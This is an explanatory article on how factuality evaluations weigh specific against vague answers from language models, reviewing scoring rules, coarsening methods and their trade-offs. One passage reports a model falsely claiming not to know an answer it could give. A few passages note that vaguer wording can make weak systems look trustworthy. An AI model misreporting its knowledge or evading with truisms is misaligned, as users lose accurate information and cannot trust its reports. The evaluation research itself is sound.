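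The same card does report answer length for HealthBench, a set of health questions graded with rubrics. OpenAI adjusts the scores because, it says, longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. On the main version of the test, a longer answer loses 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters above that length, and a shorter one gains points at the same rate.

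The adjustment changes the ranking. Before it, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 with answers averaging 2,313 characters, and Astra scored 56.9 with answers averaging 1,760. After it, Astra led by 58.3 to 56.5. OpenAI publishes both scores and the lengths, so readers can see how much of Astra's lead comes from the adjustment. The lengths also provide weak, indirect evidence about the hallucination results. Astra's HealthBench answers averaged 1,760 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged 1,764, so Astra doesn't seem to have become terser in general. But the hallucination tests used different conversations, and a character count doesn't show whether the claims became less specific.

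## How can a score give credit for specificity?

If a checklist contains the composer's full date of birth, a strict judge gives "1843" no more credit than "the nineteenth century". To give the year more credit than the century, a score needs a set of acceptable answers at different levels of detail and a weight for each level. Researchers have proposed several sets of weights, and any of the three answers about the composer can score highest, depending on which set is used.

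### Accepted answers in order of detail

In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) give each question several correct answers, ordered from most to least specific. They call this setting GRANOLA QA, short for "granularity of labels". For example, if the question is where Fiona Lewis was born, the accepted answers are Westcliff-on-Sea, then Essex, then England.

Each response gets two scores. It is accurate if it matches any answer on the list. If it matches the answer in position i, its informativeness is:

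exp(−λ × (i − 1))

The most specific correct answer earns 1, and λ controls how quickly the credit falls as answers become less specific. A wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0.

Suppose the list for the composer contains the day, the year and the century, and the model again gives them probabilities of 0.30, 0.80 and 0.99. The expected informativeness depends on λ:

| λ | Day | Year | Century |
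|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.72 | **0.81** |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | **0.49** | 0.36 |
| 1 | **0.30** | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The year scores highest for any λ between about 0.21 and 0.98. With a lower λ the century scores highest, as it does under factual precision, and with a higher λ the day scores highest, as it does on an exact-match test.

Yona and colleagues applied this to 12,452 questions, using Google's PaLM 2-L to write the coarser answers from short descriptions in the Wikidata database. They checked 358 of the answers by hand and found none false, but about 6% were trivial, such as "a music label" for a question about which music label represents a singer, and about 9% were out of order.

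Their main finding was that models of the time were often too specific. When PaLM 2-L answered normally, 49.5% of its answers matched the most specific one on the list and 44.9% matched nothing. Only 5.6% matched a coarser answer, so the model seldom gave a less specific answer when it couldn't get the details right. Asked repeatedly when the economist Mark Bils was born, ChatGPT gave three different dates, all wrong but all in the correct year, 1958.

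Their remedy, Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), uses that agreement. It samples several answers to the same question, then has a language model write the most specific answer consistent with all of them. For Bils, that would be "1958". If the samples have nothing meaningful in common, the model writes "I don't know".

With the smaller PaLM 2-M, DRAG cut wrong answers from 50% to just over a third. Telling the model to admit when it didn't know reduced errors by a similar amount, but it then declined about 20% of the questions, compared with 7% under DRAG. Coarse correct answers rose from about 5% to 20% with DRAG. These figures imply that fully specific correct answers fell from roughly 45% to 37%, so DRAG also made some already correct answers coarser. Yona and colleagues report a net gain in informativeness, but with a high enough λ, the lost detail would outweigh the gain in coarse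 correct answers.

DRAG also seemed to show that models know more about obscure subjects than ordinary tests suggest. As subjects became less popular, accuracy fell steeply when only exact answers counted, but levelled off when correct answers at any level of detail counted. Some of this apparent knowledge may be guesswork. Yona and colleagues point out that a model could guess "Russia" as the birthplace of someone with a Russian-sounding name, while guessing the right city would be much harder.

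### Training toward the most specific correct answer

A model can also be too general. In *InFact*, Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) note that a model may say Barack Obama was born in the United States when it could have named Honolulu or the hospital. They trained models with a reward of 1/√j for a correct answer at level j (higher levels are more general), 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

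In the first of two training stages, the model answers each question. If the answer is correct but not the most specific one, the model learns to give an answer from the next level up. If it is wrong, the model learns to say "I don't know". The second stage uses the reward to rank answers for preference training. Some of the 3,000 training questions ask for a list, such as the awards Obama has received, and a more complete list counts as a higher level.

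These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on GRANOLA questions:

| Model | Accuracy | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.1 | 53.4 |
| Fine-tuned only on the most specific answers | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| InFact | 74.8 | 64.2 |

GRANOLA's accuracy leaves out abstentions, but its informativeness counts them as zero, so a model can't raise the second figure simply by declining hard questions. (In one result for a smaller model, informativeness is slightly higher than accuracy, which the definitions don't allow, so small differences here deserve little weight.)

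On ordinary factual questions, much of the improvement came from abstaining. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, InFact raised the model's precision from 28.9% to 61.7%. But the model attempted only about a third of the questions, and the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 28.9% to 21.5%. Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 of the trained models' mistakes. In 13% of them, the answer was much longer than the original model's, and the researchers suspect the trained models had learned to treat length as a sign of informativeness.

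For the composer, InFact's reward would favour the century over the year. With the day, year and century as the three levels, a correct year earns 0.71 and a correct century 0.58. The expected rewards are −0.40 for the day, 0.37 for the year and 0.56 for the century. The reward for a correct answer falls only a little from the year to the century because it depends on the number of levels, not on how far apart they are.

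Researchers in image recognition face the same problem, because a picture of a golden-winged warbler is also a picture of a warbler and of a bird. In *Hedging Your Bets*, Deng, Krause and colleagues designed classifiers that name a broader category when they are uncertain. In *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026) compared rewards for training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that accepts images and tended to give answers that were too generic. They trained it on pictures of birds and tested it on flowers, food and pets.

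| Reward | Fully specific | Correct but coarser | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.5% | 43.7% | 15.4% |
| Only for fully specific answers | 56.8% | 21.2% | 21.5% |
| Fixed partial credit for coarser answers | 64.7% | 22.8% | 12.6% |
| For matching the best of ten attempts | 69.0% | 15.8% | 15.2% |

The all-or-nothing reward made the model more specific but also more often wrong. Giving partial credit, 0.75 for a closely related category and 0.5 for a broad one, produced more specific answers and fewer errors. Angheben and colleagues' own method has the model answer ten times and rewards every answer at least as specific as the best correct one. A generic answer earns full credit if the model can't do better on that picture; otherwise it earns nothing.

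But if even one of the ten attempts is a lucky guess, every cautious answer in the group gets no credit. On harder pictures of cars and aircraft, the method reduced broad answers from 74.5% to 5.1%, while errors rose from 8.1% to 14.5%. Fixed partial credit came close to it on the easier pictures, with fewer errors.

### Measuring detail by how much it narrows the range

Ellinger and Groh replace the arbitrary weights with a calculation. For dates, they assume that the reader initially knows only that the event fell within a certain 1,000-year period. A correct answer earns credit for how much it narrows that range:

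information gain = log(1,000 / years left) / log(1,000 / length of a day in years)

The "years left" are 100 for a century, 1 for a year and 1/365 for a day. Because the score uses a logarithm, each tenfold narrowing adds the same credit, about 0.18. A correct answer therefore earns 0.18 if it gives a century, 0.36 for a decade, 0.54 for a year, 0.73 for a month and 1 for a day. Core's surprise weights also use a logarithm, but only to choose which claims to check.

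For places, the score depends on the number of cities an answer leaves possible, rather than the number of years. The data contain 1,092 cities, and a typical country leaves 32 of them possible, so naming the correct country scores 0.51 and naming the correct city scores 1.

The utility of an answer is its information gain if it is correct, 0 if the model gives no answer and −1 if it is wrong. For the composer, the expected utilities are:

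- Day: 0.30 × 1 − 0.70 = −0.40
- Year: 0.80 × 0.54 − 0.20 = 0.23
- Century: 0.99 × 0.18 − 0.01 = 0.17

The year is the best choice because it gives much more information than the century and is much more likely to be correct than the day. Giving the exact date would be better only if the model were at least 62% sure of it.

The penalty of −1 is still a choice. These are the expected utilities when a wrong answer costs other amounts:

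| Cost of a wrong answer | Day | Year | Century | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | **0.43** | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.40 | **0.23** | 0.17 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.10 | 0.03 | **0.16** | 0 |
| 20 | −13.70 | −3.57 | −0.02 | **0** |

The century becomes the best answer when the cost is above about 1.3, and "I don't know" when it is above about 18.

### Teaching a model to give the year

Ellinger and Groh also trained models to choose the right level of detail themselves. They asked four open-weight models when and where well-known people were born and died, repeating each question 20 times. They looked for the most specific value that at least 16 of the 20 answers shared, and fine-tuned each model to give it. If the usable answers shared too little, they trained the model to say "I don't know". They added a small number of questions on other subjects, where the model had to rate the correct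 answer above 20 alternatives.

This training teaches a model to give details that are consistent across its samples, but those details may be false. Gemma 4 31B originally gave the film director David Lean's date of death as 20 April 1991. Its 20 samples agreed only on the month, and after training its answer was "April 1991", which is correct (he died on the 16th). But all 20 samples put the chemist Harold Urey's birth in 1898, so the trained model confidently gave that year, although he was born in 1893.

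The table shows accuracy on dates before the slash and utility multiplied by 100 after it. "Capped" means that a program coarsened every date to the same level. The researchers chose that level afterwards because it gave the highest utility on the test questions.

| Model | Original | Capped | DRAG | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 13.84% / −73.52 | 87.11% / 3.40 | 9.43% / −35.76 | 55.97% / 3.49 |
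| Ministral 3 3B | 38.36% / −23.83 | 74.53% / 15.04 | 23.27% / −32.64 | 69.50% / 29.59 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.01% / 19.98 | 83.96% / 29.25 | 71.38% / 36.11 | 70.13% / 37.50 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.00% / −2.63 | 83.33% / 29.85 | 62.89% / 20.02 | 62.58% / 15.52 |

Capping LFM's answers at the century raised accuracy from 13.84% to 87.11% without giving the model any new knowledge. The capped model's utility was only 3.40, because a correct century scores 0.18 and a wrong one scores −1, so the 13% of answers that weren't correct cancelled most of the credit. The fine-tuned model had almost the same utility, 3.49, although its accuracy was 31 percentage points lower.

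For the other models, capping answers at the year worked best. This nearly doubled Ministral's accuracy, so more than half of the answers that had failed contained the right year. Fine-tuning did much better than the cap for Ministral, and probably for Qwen, though Qwen's difference was within the margin of error.

Fine-tuning gave worse results in several cases. After fine-tuning, Gemma's date answers had about half the utility of its capped ones. On places, asking Gemma to answer at a level of detail it was confident about gave a utility of 33.03, compared with 16.52 after fine-tuning and 19.21 for the original model. Fine-tuning lowered Ministral's accuracy on places from 44.09% to 31.89%, although it raised utility. DRAG had higher utility than fine-tuning on places for Ministral and Qwen, but it needs 20 sampled answers per question, while the fine-tuned model needs one.

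Many of the gains also depend on the penalty for errors. With a penalty of 1, fine-tuning raised Ministral's utility on places from −11.97 to 4.83. With no penalty, fine-tuning lowered it from 43.93 to 11.13, and the other three models also scored lower on places. Someone who can easily check an answer might therefore prefer the original Ministral, while someone who has to rely on the answer might prefer the fine-tuned version.

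A model could raise its utility by making all its answers coarser, so Ellinger and Groh tested whether the coarsening followed the model's confidence. They used three sets of questions on other subjects and compared the quarter of answers in which the original model was least confident with the quarter in which it was most confident. For each model and question set, they calculated an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the trained model coarsened the low-confidence answers more often. When a language model judged which answers were coarser, the ratios ranged from 1.31 for LFM to 11.26 for Qwen. Because low-confidence answers might have differed in other ways from the start, they also adjusted for the original answers' length and level of detail. All the ratios were still above 1, though a few on TruthfulQA were no longer clearly above it.

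### Why "an author" is hard to beat

Dates and places have a natural scale, but it's harder to say how much "a French writer" narrows down the author of a poem. For questions without such a scale, Ellinger and Groh ranked answers instead of giving them utilities. A correct answer ranks above an abstention, which ranks above a wrong answer. If two answers are correct, the more specific one ranks higher.

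By this rule, the fine-tuned versions of the three smaller models beat the originals. Gemma's fine-tuned version was more accurate than the original (36.23% versus 25.42%) but still lost, mainly because it gave wrong answers where the original had abstained.

They then compared every model with a template that gives the most generic answer possible, such as "was written by an author" or "was married to someone". The template won more often than it lost against every model, before and after fine-tuning. These are the results for the fine-tuned models:

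| Model | Correct answers | Beat the template | Tied with it | Lost to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 38.34% | 32.96% | 5.10% | 61.90% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 36.31% | 34.36% | 1.71% | 63.93% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.77% | 32.79% | 19.15% | 48.07% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36.23% | 31.84% | 4.05% | 63.89% |

The template can't be wrong, so it beats every wrong answer and every abstention. A model wins only when its answer is both correct and more specific than the template, and the size of the win doesn't matter. Naming Voltaire as the author of a poem counts as one win, and a single wrong answer about another book cancels it.

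Qwen's result shows the problem most clearly. The fine-tuned Qwen scored higher than a system that always says "I don't know", because more than half of its answers were correct, but lower than one that always says "an author". Anyone who asks who wrote a book already knows that it has an author, so that answer is no more informative than "I don't know". The rule still scores it higher because it counts a truism as a correct answer. A utility that measured the information an answer adds to what the question already implies would give both answers 0.

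### Measuring specificity without a reference answer

To extend such a utility to any question, researchers need a way to measure the specificity of ordinary text. Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *Granuscore*, offer a measure that needs neither a correct answer nor a prepared hierarchy. It gives each phrase a score from 0 to 100, with lower scores for more specific phrases:

| Sentence | Score |
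|---|---|
| Tony Hawk was born in San Diego. | 29.32 |
| Tony Hawk was born in California. | 40.34 |
| Tony Hawk was born in the United States. | 54.77 |
| A skateboarder was born in the United States. | 74.53 |
| A sportsman was born in the United States. | 81.60 |

Granuscore uses a language model trained to place words in a mathematical space, with general concepts near the centre and specific ones farther out. It measures how far a phrase lies from the centre and how close it is to 999 fixed reference points. A second program, trained on GRANOLA's ordered answers, turns these measurements into a score. For a sentence, Granuscore averages the scores of its phrases.

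Ellinger and colleagues tested it on GRANOLA answers held out from training. It correctly ordered 89.03% of pairs from the same question and 83.76% of pairs overall, including pairs from different questions, such as "skateboarder" and "California". Counting words did no better than chance on either test.

Full chatbot answers are harder to compare for specificity. In their later study, Ellinger and Groh had two annotators compare 200 pairs of answers and say which was more specific, if either. The two agreed on 68% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55, usually considered moderate. A year is clearly more specific than a century, but two answers are hard to rank when one names a place and the other gives a date. After discussing their disagreements, the annotators judged 21 pairs impossible to compare.

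Granuscore did well on short GRANOLA answers but less well on whole sentences. On the 162 pairs that the annotators could rank or call equal, it matched their final labels only 58% of the time (kappa 0.26). Word count did slightly better, at 64% (0.38), and a combination of the two reached 70% (0.48). GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model given the same instructions as the annotators, reached 75% (0.57).

Granuscore also measures only how specific the wording is. Adding "and set a new record" to "The skateboarder won the competition" gives the reader more information but refers to the skateboarder at the same level of detail. The score doesn't depend on truth either, so a false birthplace scores as well as a real one. When Ellinger and colleagues scored answers from six models, the wrong answers were the most specific on average, at 66.0, compared with 69.6 for correct ones (lower scores mean more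 specific wording). They suggest using Granuscore as a training signal. Rewarding low scores alone would encourage models to invent details, so the reward would have to be combined with an accuracy check.

### Who decides what detail is worth?

Each of these scores depends on a judgement about what the reader wants. Cohen and colleagues assume that people want the most informative correct answer, and acknowledge that other users or applications may need something else. Ellinger and Groh likewise note that their fixed penalty and starting range do not account for how the value of information varies with context.

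The starting range can matter as much as the penalty. Suppose the reader already knows that the composer was born in the nineteenth century. The range is then 100 years instead of 1,000, and a correct century earns no credit. The expected utility of giving the century falls from 0.17 to −0.01, slightly worse than saying "I don't know", while giving the year is still worthwhile at 0.15. The same vague answer could therefore help a student who knows nothing about the composer but waste a biographer's time.

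A single published score can't suit both readers, but a developer could report results for several penalties and starting ranges, so that readers can see whether a model's lead depends on the weights. Ellinger and Groh do part of this by showing utility with and without a penalty.

Another option is to let the user set the weights. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) does this for the penalty for errors, using a rescaled version of Kalai and colleagues' rule in which each question has its own confidence threshold. The rule has no weight for detail, so a user who wants at least the year would still have to ask for it.

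Models don't necessarily respond to such incentives. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for wrong answers and found that models kept answering difficult questions even when the likely loss was far greater than the reward. On two hard sets of questions, their average utility became negative as the penalty increased.

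## When is a less specific answer the better answer?

When a model is fairly sure of a composer's birth year but not the day, answering "1843" conveys what it knows without guessing the rest. Hedging a full date works less well because, as Ellinger and Groh point out, the reader can't tell from "probably" whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt.

The choice matters more in long answers, where one doubtful detail may appear among many sound ones. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv give an example in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*. In February 2023, a demonstration of Google's chatbot Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The claim was wrong by nearly two decades, and Google's parent company lost roughly $100 billion in market value. Saying only that the telescope had taken pictures of such planets would have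 been correct and still informative.

Since 2025, researchers have built several systems that deliberately make answers less specific. They had to decide how much less specific to make them, and how to show that the answers were still worth reading.

### A claim that covers the likely answers

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, describe a system for short answers. All three also worked on Core, the filter that removes generic claims before scoring. The new system works in five steps:

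1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answers the same question 100 times.
2. A language model groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "NYC" and "New York City", and a program counts the answers in each group.
3. Starting with the largest group, a language model repeatedly adds the groups most similar to those already chosen. This produces a series of nested sets, each containing the one before.
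4. GPT-4o writes a claim for each set that should fit every answer in it and none of the answers outside it.
5. Tests on held-out questions determine how many of the 100 answers a set must cover to keep the error rate below a chosen limit.

In the third step, similarity matters more than frequency. Suppose a model, asked when Brexit happened, usually answers 2020, sometimes 2016 and occasionally 2019. The system adds 2019 first because it is closer to 2020. If the system added the most frequent answers first, it would often be hard to describe the set without also covering answers outside it.

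In the fourth step, if the question is which US city is the largest and the set contains Los Angeles and New York but not Chicago, the claim might be that the largest city is on the coast. The prompt presents the answers as the beliefs of a person who may be mistaken. Without this framing, GPT-4o often ignored the false answers instead of summarizing the whole set.

One test question was where the performer Pepi Litman was born. The model's most common answer was Kyiv, which is wrong. The claim for a larger set of answers was "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", which is also wrong. The next claim dropped the region, leaving only a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine, and it passed. The reader learns the country but little else, since many cities could count as major cultural centers.

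The method is called conformal because its last step uses examples with known answers to put a limit on future errors. A statistical test checks each possible cut-off, from 1 to 100 covered answers, and keeps those where the error rate is reliably low enough. The resulting guarantee applies to the average over similar questions, not to any particular answer, and it depends on what the grader counts as an error.

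That grader was very lenient. Jiang and colleagues adapted SimpleQA's grading instructions so that a response would not fail for being too general. Under these instructions, "Something" is acceptable when the correct answer is "Lion", and so is "Somebody wrote it" when the question is who wrote *The Great Gatsby*.

This affects how we should read one of the main results, that a small model became more factual than GPT-4o on SimpleQA by answering less specifically. Under these rules, a program that answered every question with "something" or "somebody" would also beat GPT-4o, whose accuracy was 38.2%. The small model also relied on GPT-4o to write its less specific claims. A fairer comparison would let GPT-4o make its own answers less specific too.

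If the system had retreated to truisms like "something", its accuracy on SimpleQA would have been close to 100%, but it rose only to roughly 50%. Jiang and colleagues also measured how much information each claim carried, meaning how surprising it was given the question. They replaced people's names with "PersonX" so that the measure couldn't draw on knowledge about them. The information fell steadily as the sets grew. When they simply told the small model to rewrite its answers until it was confident enough, the answers quickly lost most of their information.

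Sampling 100 answers is expensive, so the researchers also trained the small model to rewrite a claim directly at a requested level of confidence. Some of the results are sensible. A village's location changes from the Kolhapur district to a district of Maharashtra. Others are close to useless:

| Original claim | Rewritten to be "confident" |
|---|---|
| Carl Rackemann played 10 One-Day Internationals. | The number he played is a positive integer. |
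| Zia Fatehabadi used the "radif" in his ghazals. | The radif is a traditional feature of ghazals in classical Urdu poetry. |
| Tim Whitnall was born on May 12, 1954. | There is no available information about his birthdate. |

The claim about Rackemann is obviously true, and the one about the radif is filler because it is no longer about Fatehabadi. The claim about Whitnall turns the model's ignorance into a statement about the world. That statement may well be false, and it isn't a less specific version of the original.

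### The most specific claim the model is confident in

Goren and colleagues extended coarsening to whole biographies and other long answers. Their method, Selective Abstraction, splits an answer into atomic claims, and the model rates its confidence in each from 0 to 100. For every claim rated below a chosen threshold, the model writes a series of coarser versions. "Born in Warsaw, Poland" becomes "born in Poland" and then "born in Europe". The model rates its confidence in each version, and the program keeps the most specific one above the threshold, or drops the claim if none qualifies. The model then combines the remaining claims into a new text.

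Each version is supposed to follow from the one before. The researchers checked 582 of these steps by hand, and in 96.2% of them the later version did follow and was less specific.

They evaluated the method with two measures. Risk is the share of claims in the final text that Wikipedia doesn't support, so it is 1 minus factual precision. Coverage is the share of the original answer's information that remains. They calculate the information in a claim from the number of things it could describe:

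information = 1 − log(number that fit the claim) / log(number of that kind)

At the time, Wikidata listed 12,352,844 people. Of these, 20,313 were born in London, so "born in London" scores 0.39. "Born in England" matches 135,340 people and scores 0.28, while "is a person" matches everyone and scores 0. Like Ellinger and Groh's score for dates, this measure gives credit for narrowing the possibilities, but it also works for other kinds of claims.

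The counts are only a rough guide, because Wikidata is incomplete. When an AI agent estimated the same numbers through web research, its information scores differed from the Wikidata ones by 0.135 on average, more than the difference between the scores for London and England. Coverage also doesn't measure truth, so keeping a false birthplace doesn't lower an answer's coverage.

As the threshold rises, both risk and coverage tend to fall. Plotting one against the other gives a curve, and a smaller area under it means fewer errors for the same amount of retained information. These are the areas, multiplied by 100, for Selective Abstraction and for a simpler method that removes doubtful claims:

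| Model | Biographies: removal | Biographies: abstraction | LongFact: removal | LongFact: abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.64 | 7.49 | 13.99 | 12.50 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.43 | 44.56 | 36.42 | 28.99 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.96 | 59.03 | 32.38 | 27.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 46.99 | 40.31 | 15.79 | 14.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.90 | 41.09 | 30.27 | 27.26 |

Coarsening did better than removal for every model on both sets of questions. The average improvement was 20.68% on biographies and 13.24% on LongFact, and the largest was 35.61%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies.

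The ordered series of coarser claims accounts for only a small part of this. Results were nearly as good when the model rewrote each doubtful claim freely, with Selective Abstraction's area only 7% to 8% smaller on average. Working claim by claim seems to matter more. Asking the model to revise its whole answer usually left more errors at the same coverage, as did DRAG's method of merging several sampled answers.

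Whether a less specific answer is better depends largely on how well the model's confidence separates true claims from false ones. For gpt-oss-120b, a randomly chosen correct claim had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 74% of the time. That is well above chance, but many errors will still have high confidence.

For example, gpt-oss-20b wrote a biography of the film director George Cukor in which 70% of the claims failed. With the threshold at 75, "August 4 1899" became "the 1890s", which is correct, but the new version still gave his death as August 1993 at 94. He died in January 1983 at 83. With the threshold at 98, the failure rate dropped to 17% and coverage to 18%, and the false death date was replaced by a statement that Cukor was an older adult at the end of his life.

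Treating each claim separately can also distort the whole answer. An answer about the Ice Bucket Challenge, a fundraising campaign for research into the disease ALS, originally included $115 million raised in eight weeks and another $2.8 million raised during the 2010s. With the threshold at 90, only the $2.8 million remained. A reader of the edited version would think the campaign had been a minor success, although it raised about $115 million.

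### Which answers does coarsening improve?

Retained information is only a stand-in for usefulness, so Goren and colleagues also compared 100 edited answers with the originals. Three runs of GPT-5.6 Sol each chose the more useful answer in each pair without being told which was the original. They had to consider both correctness and relevant information, and they could look up facts. A person who judged 30 of the pairs agreed with the majority of the runs on 25.

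| Model that wrote the answer | Edited version preferred | Tie | Original preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 5 | 12 |

Coarsening helped the four open models but made GPT-5.2's answers worse more often than better. In many of the comparisons that GPT-5.2's edited answers lost, both versions were about equally correct, but the original was more detailed or better organized. The edited version won when it had removed an important error and kept the core of the answer. On biographies, coarsening had its largest advantage over removal with GPT-5.2, so beating removal doesn't mean that an answer needed editing.

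These numbers are rough, with only 20 pairs per model, but the pattern makes sense. Replacing details with safe generalities removes many errors when most of the details are wrong, but mostly removes correct details when nearly all of them are right. Coarsening should therefore become less useful as models become more accurate, unless their confidence also becomes a better indicator of which details are wrong.

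### Coarsening compared with deletion

In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues propose a simpler procedure called compositional selective specificity. For each claim in a draft, the system writes one less specific version, then chooses whether to show the original, the less specific version or nothing. It bases the choice on how well the available evidence seems to support each version, rather than on the model's confidence in its own memory.

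The system shows the original claim if its support score is above one threshold, and otherwise shows the coarser version if that is above a second threshold. The researchers set both thresholds on held-out data. They required a cautious estimate of the share of unsupported claims to be below 10%, and then chose the pair of thresholds with the highest utility:

utility = (supported original claims + 0.6 × supported coarser claims − unsupported claims) / all claims in the draft

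The procedure was tested on the 11,705 claims in GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 LongFact prompts. "Specificity kept" gives a weight of 1 to each claim left in its original form and 0.6 to each claim made coarser, whether or not the claim is supported. Claims that the system leaves out add nothing.

| Method | Claims shown | Precision | Specificity kept | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 11,705 | 0.923 | 1.000 | 0.846 |
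| Withholding whole answers | 7,365 | 0.983 | 0.629 | 0.607 |
| Deleting doubtful claims | 10,823 | 0.988 | 0.925 | 0.902 |
| Coarsening, fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 0.993 | 0.863 | 0.852 |
| Coarsening, calibrated thresholds | 11,085 | 0.987 | 0.938 | 0.913 |

Withholding whole answers was the worst choice, because it discarded more than a third of the claims to avoid errors in 8% of them. Calibrated coarsening had the highest utility, but most of the gain came from deleting doubtful claims, which raised utility by 0.056. Adding coarser versions raised it by another 0.011.

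The totals imply that the calibrated system showed only about 260 coarser claims, roughly 2% of the draft, and that the evidence supported about 245 of them. Keeping the coarser claims is better than deleting them if each is worth more than about 0.07 of an original claim. The advantage over deletion is small, but it doesn't depend much on the choice of 0.6.

The fixed weight causes a different problem, because every coarser version earns the same credit. For the composer, the expected utility is −0.40 for the full date, 0.28 for the year and 0.58 for the century. The century therefore scores highest, as it did under InFact's reward. The system considers only one coarser version, so the reader gets the year only if the language model offers it as that version.

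The fixed thresholds made the system coarsen claims too readily. In a smaller trial with 757 claims, they produced a precision of 0.996 but a utility of only 0.584, and the published figures imply that about 95% of the claims shown were coarser versions. Calibration raised utility to 0.929 and lowered precision only to 0.993. Precision alone would still favor the version that made nearly every claim vaguer.

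### Letting the user choose

If a developer makes every answer less specific by the same amount, the result might suit a doctor but annoy someone preparing for a pub quiz. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the user set the required accuracy instead. A user might ask for a biography in which at least 90% of the claims are correct, and the model should then include as much information as it can while meeting that target.

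To create training examples, they had Mistral-7B write biographies of 500 people. A program then removed the claims in which the model was least confident until the rest met the requested level, and the researchers trained the model on the shortened texts. The method therefore teaches a model to delete doubtful claims, not to coarsen them. This is how often biographies of 183 other people met the requested level:

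| Method | At least 80% correct | At least 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Level stated in the prompt | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Level stated, after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Without training, stating the desired accuracy in the prompt made no useful difference. Goren and colleagues found much the same when they put confidence thresholds into prompts for two gpt-oss models. Training helped, but a user who asked for 90% accuracy still got it only about one time in eight. A user who wanted at least 80% would have done better to ask for 100%, since 23.6% of the answers to that request were entirely correct.

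Gong and colleagues also report that the trained model gave more information at a given level of accuracy. But they measured information as the total number of claims, including false ones, so this result is weak evidence about how specific the answers were.

Goren and colleagues use answers with known errors to choose a confidence threshold for a target error rate. In repeated tests, the average error rate came close to the target. Meeting an average is an easier goal than Gong and colleagues', because good biographies can offset a few bad ones.

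### How can we tell caution from evasion?

Huang and colleagues warn that their own method, Selective Abstraction, could make a weak system look trustworthy by making its claims less specific. The worry is reasonable, since readers trusted biographies more when vaguer wording replaced the errors. The method can also produce text with almost no content. In one demonstration, gpt-oss-120b described social media in 2035, and with the threshold at 95, only one sentence remained, about users meeting online and interacting with software systems.

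A vague answer looks the same whether the model lacks the detail or omits it to avoid the risk of an error. Three tests can help distinguish these cases, but researchers have so far carried out only two of them properly.

The first test is whether a model gives less specific answers when it is less confident, as all four of Ellinger and Groh's fine-tuned models did. Selective Abstraction does this by design, so the remaining question is whether its confidence estimates are reliable.

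*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a score for how closely the wording of an answer follows the model's confidence, where 1 is perfect. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, so their hedges are only a weak guide to their confidence. The results for abstention are more encouraging. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B abstained more often as its confidence fell. By default, though, it usually answered unless its confidence was below about 39%.

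A model can pass this test and still be too vague. If it replaced every date it was less than 99% sure of with a century, its specificity would depend on its confidence, but it would withhold a lot of correct information.

The second test is to ask for the missing detail. If a model answers "1843" and then gives the right day whenever someone asks for it, it could have given the full date at first. If the days it gives are wrong or keep changing, the year was the better answer. None of these studies ran this test on coarsened answers.

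The closest example concerns claims of ignorance. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026), a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal when asked directly, but claimed not to know when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?" This is only one example, but it shows that a model's claim of ignorance can be false.

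This test is partly possible for systems that edit a finished draft, because the original detail can still be checked. Huang and colleagues don't report the result, but their totals allow an estimate. The calibrated system coarsened or removed about 880 claims, only about 13% of which the evidence had supported as first written. With fixed thresholds, the system changed about 2,900 claims, of which the evidence had supported about 70%. Both versions had a precision of about 99%, even though most of the details lost with fixed thresholds were correct.

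The third test is whether developers report how much information remains alongside precision, as Huang and colleagues recommend. All four groups did this in some form, but some measures are better than others. Gong and colleagues count claims, which can't show whether the claims have become less specific. Goren and colleagues' coverage measure can show this, but it doesn't account for whether the details are true. Huang and colleagues also report supported specificity, which counts specificity only in claims that the evidence supports. In the small trial, calibration raised it from 0.588 to 0.936 while precision barely changed.
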